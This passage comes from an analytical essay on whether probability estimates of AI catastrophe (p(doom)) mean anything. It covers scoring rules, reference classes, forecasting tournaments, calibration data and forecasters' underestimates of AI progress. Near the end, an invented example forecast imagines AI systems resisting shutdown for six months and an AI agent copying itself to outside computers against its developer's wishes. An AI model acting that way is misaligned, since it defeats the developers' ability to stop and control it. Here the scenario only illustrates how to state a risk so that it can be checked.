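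They also suspect that scoring rules encourage exaggeration. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, so they argue that an unsure forecaster will choose the high end of her range. In a note they concede that the rule rewards reporting the average of the range. A forecaster might be 90% sure that the risk is one in a million and think there is a 10% chance that it is one in ten. Her average is then 1%, ten thousand times her median. The average is the right figure for deciding how much to spend on prevention, even if it looks inflated, because it includes the possibility that the danger is large.

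### An unknown risk is not a small one

Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons estimates might be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, a high p(doom) can signal commitment among people who work on AI safety, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction. They leave out reasons estimates might be too low because they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

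A commenter on LessWrong objected to this omission and to Narayanan and Kapoor's treating an unknowable risk as a low one. They recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and the commenter asked why they don't also require policies to help if the risk is high. The complaint is fair, because if the forecasts are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, the true risk could be much higher than forecast as well as much lower. Alexander had made much the same complaint about Cowen.

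Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that numbers help people discuss policy even when nobody can calculate them from a model. She pointed out that words such as "negligible" are also forecasts, but vaguer. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which they say is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic. They meant to show that people interpret the same number differently, but readers can also infer from the comment that their own threshold is around 0.015%, which an adjective could not have conveyed.

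Hickman also wanted people to say how their estimates would change if particular events happened. In her example, one person puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both consider an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise the catastrophe estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise the estimate only to 10.2%.

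The first person's numbers are incoherent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, already gives a one-in-100,000 chance, which is ten times her original estimate. This error in the example somewhat supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the first person had just said "very unlikely".

Her evidence from real forecasting is less helpful for AI. Metaculus users put the chance of Russia invading Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while published commentary conflicted. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasts summarised confusing news well, but that question was settled within three months, and forecasters had troop movements to watch.

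Narayanan and Kapoor have continued to avoid probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to take decades. They write that they have not tried to quantify probabilities and aim to describe the median outcome. But a median is itself a claim about probability, and it doesn't measure the risk of catastrophe. Someone can expect AI to behave like electricity in the median case and still think there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone.

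AI as Normal Technology recommends resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and adapt, not the stability of a probability estimate. A later guide to the essay contrasts this with "the false comfort of prediction". It cites Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the years to 2026, which was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still make resilience central. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and want a broad portfolio of defences. A portfolio is sensible when nobody knows the risk, but a government with a limited budget has to divide it among the defences, and it can't do that without some view of which dangers are more likely.

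### What would prove 30% wrong

Two essays from 2026 go further than Narayanan and Kapoor. *Not Even Wrong*, from the Cosmos Institute, compares p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. Anyone could check his figure against the next year's records. The essay argues that someone whose p(doom) is 30% can't be shown wrong in this way, because she can say she gave a good outcome a 70% chance if AI turns out well, and that she warned everyone if it ends in catastrophe.

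The Institute claims that no observation could settle a dispute between someone at 95% and someone at 50%. No single outcome can refute a 30% chance of rain either, but outcomes still count as evidence. Suppose the 95% and 50% figures are for extinction by 2100, and people are still alive in 2101. The first person gave that result a 5% chance and the second gave it 50%, so it favours the second by ten to one. It would favour someone at 1% over someone at 30% by only 1.4 to one. The objection is therefore much stronger against moderate figures than against extreme ones. However, evidence that arrives in 2101 cannot help a government decide what to do today.

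The Institute trusts superforecasters' probabilities on questions like those they have answered before, but doubts that their skill extends to predicting extinction caused by AI, for much the same reason as Narayanan and Kapoor.

It also borrows an argument from the philosopher Alan Hájek, who holds that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability, not only frequentism. Before giving a one-off event a probability, even a subjective one, a person has to decide what kind of event it is. AI extinction could be a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence, and each description suggests a different probability.

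Hájek's argument is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks subjective probability escapes the reference class problem. But it applies equally to Greece leaving the euro and the invasion of Ukraine, and good forecasters do well on such questions, so it doesn't show that the resulting numbers are useless. Forecasters consider several reference classes, weigh them and later find out how well they did. With AI extinction, they can still consider and weigh reference classes, but they can't check their accuracy afterward.

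The Institute then addresses "shmrobability", Alexander's offer to replace the word "probability" as long as people treat the number the same way. It answers that the number is either a rough heuristic, which people should keep out of expected-value calculations, or a serious input to policy, which has to meet the standards for one. But a rough number can be good enough for a calculation if the answer doesn't depend on its exact value. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk, and is worth adopting if it removes at least 0.1 percentage points. It is then worth adopting if the risk is at least 1%, so people who put the risk at 5% and 50% can both support it. People who put it at 0.4% and 5% would disagree about the measure, so the Institute's warning applies in their case.

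It suggests policies such as cheap and reversible measures, thresholds for observable harm, and milestones that a programme must reach before it gets more money. These are good ideas whatever the risk is. But they would protect poorly against a catastrophe that came without much observable harm first, so even relying on them involves a judgment about how AI might go wrong.

### Two people and the same evidence

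*Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* calls a probability canonical if it stays about the same across all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical in this sense, but the essay argues that p(doom) is not.

Suppose two people start with odds of AI catastrophe of 1:9 and 9:1, or 10% and 90%. Evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will end in catastrophe as if it won't would change their odds to 10:9 and 90:1, or about 53% and 99%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would bring them to about 92% and 99.9%, so they would nearly agree. But evidence that is equally likely either way would leave them at 10% and 90%, however many years they spent collecting it.

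The author traces the different starting points to the ideas people think in. An ideal reasoner of the kind Shapira described halves a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. Three bits, less than it takes to store a single letter, can therefore change the odds by a factor of eight. If catastrophe is three bits shorter to describe than safety in one person's vocabulary and three bits longer in another's, the first person starts at odds of 8:1 for catastrophe and the second at 1:8.

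News can also push the two people's estimates further apart. Suppose a company releases a model that finds many unknown security flaws in software. One person concludes that AI is advancing faster than humans can control it, and doubles her odds of catastrophe. The other concludes that the release will alert regulators to the danger, and halves hers. Their estimates move from 90% and 10% to about 95% and 5%.

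All this assumes that the theories have predicted the same events so far, which the essay doesn't establish. The commenter who argued that everyday evidence bears on AI catastrophe also asked about aliens who had never seen a meteor strike but could see a meteor the size of the Moon approaching their planet. They would know from physics what to expect. The author agreed, but replied that those aliens would understand the mechanism, while people disagree about the mechanism for AI. That is true, but the person who expected the security flaws to prompt regulators to act can check whether they did, and she should be less optimistic if they didn't.

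The essay also argues that if doom means the permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite stretch of history can confirm it, because humanity might always recover later. The author infers that any workable rule for classifying futures will get some of them wrong. This is a problem only for the broadest definitions of doom, since an observer in 2100 could check whether all humans were dead.

As a solution, the author proposes that rival camps name events that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing power on its own, and agree in advance whether each event should raise or lower their estimates.

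Alexander's side and Narayanan and Kapoor's disagree about recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that makes better AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Alexander wrote in reply to them, calls this the biggest disagreement and predicts that self-improvement will begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in AI as Normal Technology that it wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology. Kapoor and colleagues now plan regular tests of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

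If later agents pass, Alexander would presumably become more worried, while Kapoor and Narayanan could say that the outside obstacles remain. So the two sides would also need to agree on a test of those obstacles. Slow adoption by businesses wouldn't be a sufficient test because, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it.

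## What forecasting records show and how to state AI risk

Alexander says good forecasters' estimates are calibrated, agree with one another, change sensibly with the news and lead to better decisions. Researchers have tested some of these properties on elections, wars and AI benchmarks. Nobody can test them directly on forecasts of human extinction, so the case for trusting those forecasts depends heavily on how well the shorter-term results generalize.

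### The value of an extra digit

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. Their written report to President Kennedy said it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tell this story before measuring how much accuracy forecasters lose when their estimates are no more precise than words.

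Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy, which supports Alexander's claim about calibration. Their data come from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

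To test precision, Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0% to 100% into a few equal categories and rounded each forecast to the middle of its category. US intelligence analysts distinguish about seven categories with phrases like "very unlikely". Three categories correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and two to "likely" and "unlikely". The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, so higher percentages mean a greater loss of accuracy.

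| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' losses from rounding look very large partly because their scores on many questions were already close to zero. Someone who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. If her forecast is rounded to the middle of the lowest of seven categories, about 7%, her score rises to 0.005, which is almost thirteen times worse, although both forecasts were good. On the median question, rounding to seven categories worsened superforecasters' scores by about 10%.

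Many estimates of AI catastrophe are below 14%, which puts them in the lowest category. Precision in that range greatly improved superforecasters' scores, but for forecasters as a whole, rounding such low estimates slightly improved the median score. So the difference between a superforecaster's 2% and her 7% may well be meaningful, at least on the kind of question used in the tournament, but there is less reason to think so for most other people.

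The Astral Codex Ten essay goes further and claims that when a superforecaster says 23%, the event really does happen closer to 23% of the time than 20%. Friedman and colleagues found that the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability, which are some nine percentage points apart. Their result supports using percentages instead of words, but it doesn't establish that the last digit of 23% means anything. (Their method was conservative, so it doesn't show that the digit is worthless either.)

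The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed. Precision still helped on the tournament's longer questions, but Friedman and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether it helps with forecasts several years ahead. The end of the century is about 350 times as far away as the average closing date was.

### Estimates that stay apart

Forecasters still disagree about the danger from AI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results Narayanan and Kapoor cite, ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Few changed their minds after months of discussion, and the final median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters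 and 3% among AI experts.

Individual estimates varied widely around those medians. Seven participants said exactly zero. Among the rest, the 5th percentile was below one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a longer discussion that the Institute then arranged between people worried about AI and sceptics. The two groups' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe this century were about 20 percentage points apart, and neither group moved much. They also looked for questions that would be settled soon and might bring their estimates closer together, but one of the best was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

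The two groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. So a large part of their disagreement seems to be about how soon AI could do serious harm and how bad that harm would be.

The tournament's forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they are mainly of historical interest. The Institute now surveys a panel of experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 members, who work in industry, universities and policy. Tetlock is a co-author, as is Narayanan, who doesn't object to researchers making such forecasts.

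In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave this a 0.3% chance by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 2% by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow and leaves AI as a capable assistant, and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at physical and cognitive tasks by 2030.

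These figures don't show whether experts have become more worried since 2022, because killing a tenth of humanity is a much less extreme outcome than killing everyone. But experts and superforecasters now agree fairly closely on some nearer-term questions. The median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gives 70%.

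*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest published survey of AI researchers, questioned 2,778 of them in 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. A separate group, asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second question describes a narrower event, so its probability can't be higher. If a change of wording can double the median, a difference between 3% in one survey and 5% in another means very little.

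Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People can agree on that policy while holding very different probabilities of catastrophe.

### Progress that forecasters missed

How forecasters handle news about AI is easier to check, since many of their predictions about its abilities can now be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament settled by mid-2025. Four concerned AI's abilities: its scores on three benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY) and when it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

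On average, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but on each question the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. The biggest surprise for both was AI reaching gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

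Superforecasters and experts had both expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than the world got, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Their more recent forecasts have also been too slow. In spring 2026 the Institute asked its panel about the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, publishes this measure, which then stood at an hour and a half. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters expected 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Before the survey closed, METR reported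 a model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were a little too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 was higher than most people expected but still too low, as AI reached 94% by September.

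The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one. A few months earlier, top forecasters had given AI a 5% chance of solving one that year.

A single event that forecasters gave a 5% chance doesn't discredit them when it happens, since about one in twenty such events should. Repeated errors in the same direction are more worrying, but they aren't independent, because faster AI progress in general would produce many of them at once. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail there. This is a substantial concession, since his 2024 argument relied partly on good forecasters' records.

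Forecasters change their minds when they see they have been wrong. The Institute asks its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and agriculture at level 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average superforecaster's expectation rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the average expert's rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters started lower and moved further, responding to news in the right direction but later than the experts.

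An extinction estimate combines the chance that sufficiently powerful AI will exist with the chance that such AI would kill everyone, so superforecasters' 0.38% need not be too low by a similar factor to their benchmark forecasts. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 put these chances at 40% and 1%, which gives 0.4%. If benchmark results have since convinced her that powerful AI is certain to arrive, her estimate rises to 1%, still only a third of the experts' 3%. To go higher, she would have to raise the chance that such AI would kill everyone, and a mathematics score is little evidence about that.

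The tournament's data don't settle the matter. Participants who were more accurate on the 38 questions were as worried about extinction as those who were less accurate. Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters underestimated what AI could do but correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

No one can yet show that relying on these estimates leads to better decisions either, as Alexander says it does for his oil trader. Relying on forecasts may improve decisions about nearer risks. The median expert on the panel expects Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. A bank can plan its security spending around those figures and later find out how accurate they were. But a government that acts on a 2% chance of catastrophe and then sees none won't know whether its policy worked, the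 risk was always negligible, or it was just lucky.

Automated forecasters don't remove this difficulty. In September 2026 the Institute launched a dashboard where AI models continually estimate the chance of various catastrophes. Alexander writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but they have underestimated AI progress too. When the Institute tested them about a year earlier, they also did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), which a government most needs answered when choosing a policy.

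### How a bare percentage misleads

Evan Hubinger's estimate from September 2026 was clearer than most because it specified both an event and a deadline. He wrote that AI could kill all humans and said, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", which means by roughly September 2036.

Two articles soon misstated the deadline. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but then describes his figure as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. Five days later, the Irish Times used the same date in a headline, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). If a 10% risk is spread evenly over the decade, the chance of extinction in the first 4.3 years, up to the end of 2030, is only about 4% (1 − 0.9^0.43 ≈ 0.044). If the danger grows as AI improves, the chance by 2030 is even lower.

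Shendruk objects that the 10% sounds scientific without being based on data. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, likewise describes p(doom) as making up a number to avoid keeping track of a complicated question. Their complaint is reasonable when the number appears alone, as it usually does. Isaac King's complaint that people use p(doom) for different events also still applies. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, but that statement has no date. A newspaper could call any of the following figures a p(doom):

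| Source | Event | Deadline | Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | None | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Slow progress to 2030 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Rapid progress to 2030 | 10% |
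| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 2036 | None | Over 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None | None | About 50% |

Hubinger is far more pessimistic than the panel, although both give a figure of 10%. He gives that probability to a worse event, 64 years sooner, without assuming rapid progress. It is fairer to compare his figure with the panel's overall estimate of 2% for a smaller catastrophe by 2050.

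People also describe the same number differently, as Lina Khan's optimistic 15% showed. But numbers are very useful when people disagree as much as Max Tegmark and Dean Ball do. Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, has a p(doom) above 90%, and Ball, a policy analyst who advised the Trump administration on AI, puts his below 0.1%. Both could truthfully say that AI carries some risk of catastrophe. Tegmark's odds are at least 9 to 1 and Ball's are at most 1 to 999, so they differ by a factor of at least about 9,000. Ball would need roughly four independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if Tegmark is right, to reach Tegmark's figure. They may have somewhat different events or assumptions in mind, and asking about those would be a good way to start a conversation.

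### Turning a warning into a forecast

After Hubinger's post the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports. A reader can't tell whether "meaningful" is 1% or 40%, or whether the near term ends in 2027 or 2035. A forecaster with a similar worry could write something like this. The numbers are invented and aren't Christiano's:

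> There is a 4% chance that by the end of 2030 AI systems will kill at least a million people and keep running for six months while their developers and a national government try to shut them down. The chance is 1% if the United States and China agree by the end of 2027 to pause AI development, and 5% if they don't. I give that agreement a 25% chance. I am 80% sure that my overall estimate at the end of 2027 will be between 1% and 12%. I am worried mainly because AI agents are improving quickly and companies may rely on them to check each other. My estimate isn't higher because an AI would need a lot of hardware to resist a shutdown, and people can still disconnect it. I give a 10% chance that by the end of 2027 an independent evaluator will report an AI agent copying itself to outside computers and running there for a week against its developer's wishes. I would raise my estimate to 13%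 if that happened and lower it to 3% if it didn't.

The forecast replaces "irreversible" with six months of failed shutdown attempts, because nobody could confirm that a loss of control was permanent. The forecast differs slightly from the original warning, but people could check it.

Readers can also check whether the numbers are consistent. A 75% chance of 5% and a 25% chance of 1% average to 4%, as do a 10% chance of 13% and a 90% chance of 3%. Readers need the range as well as the 4% to judge how resilient the estimate is.

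The worried and sceptical groups found that choosing the nearer question is the hardest part. Researchers have tried to do this systematically by turning interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how much each answer would change their minds about extinction by 2100. By their estimates, the questions due to be settled in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Nobody will know until 2030 whether the answers really change their minds as much as they expect.

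A newspaper won't print all four paragraphs, but it could print "a 4% chance that AI nobody can shut down kills a million people by the end of 2030", which takes little more space than "a p(doom) of 4%".
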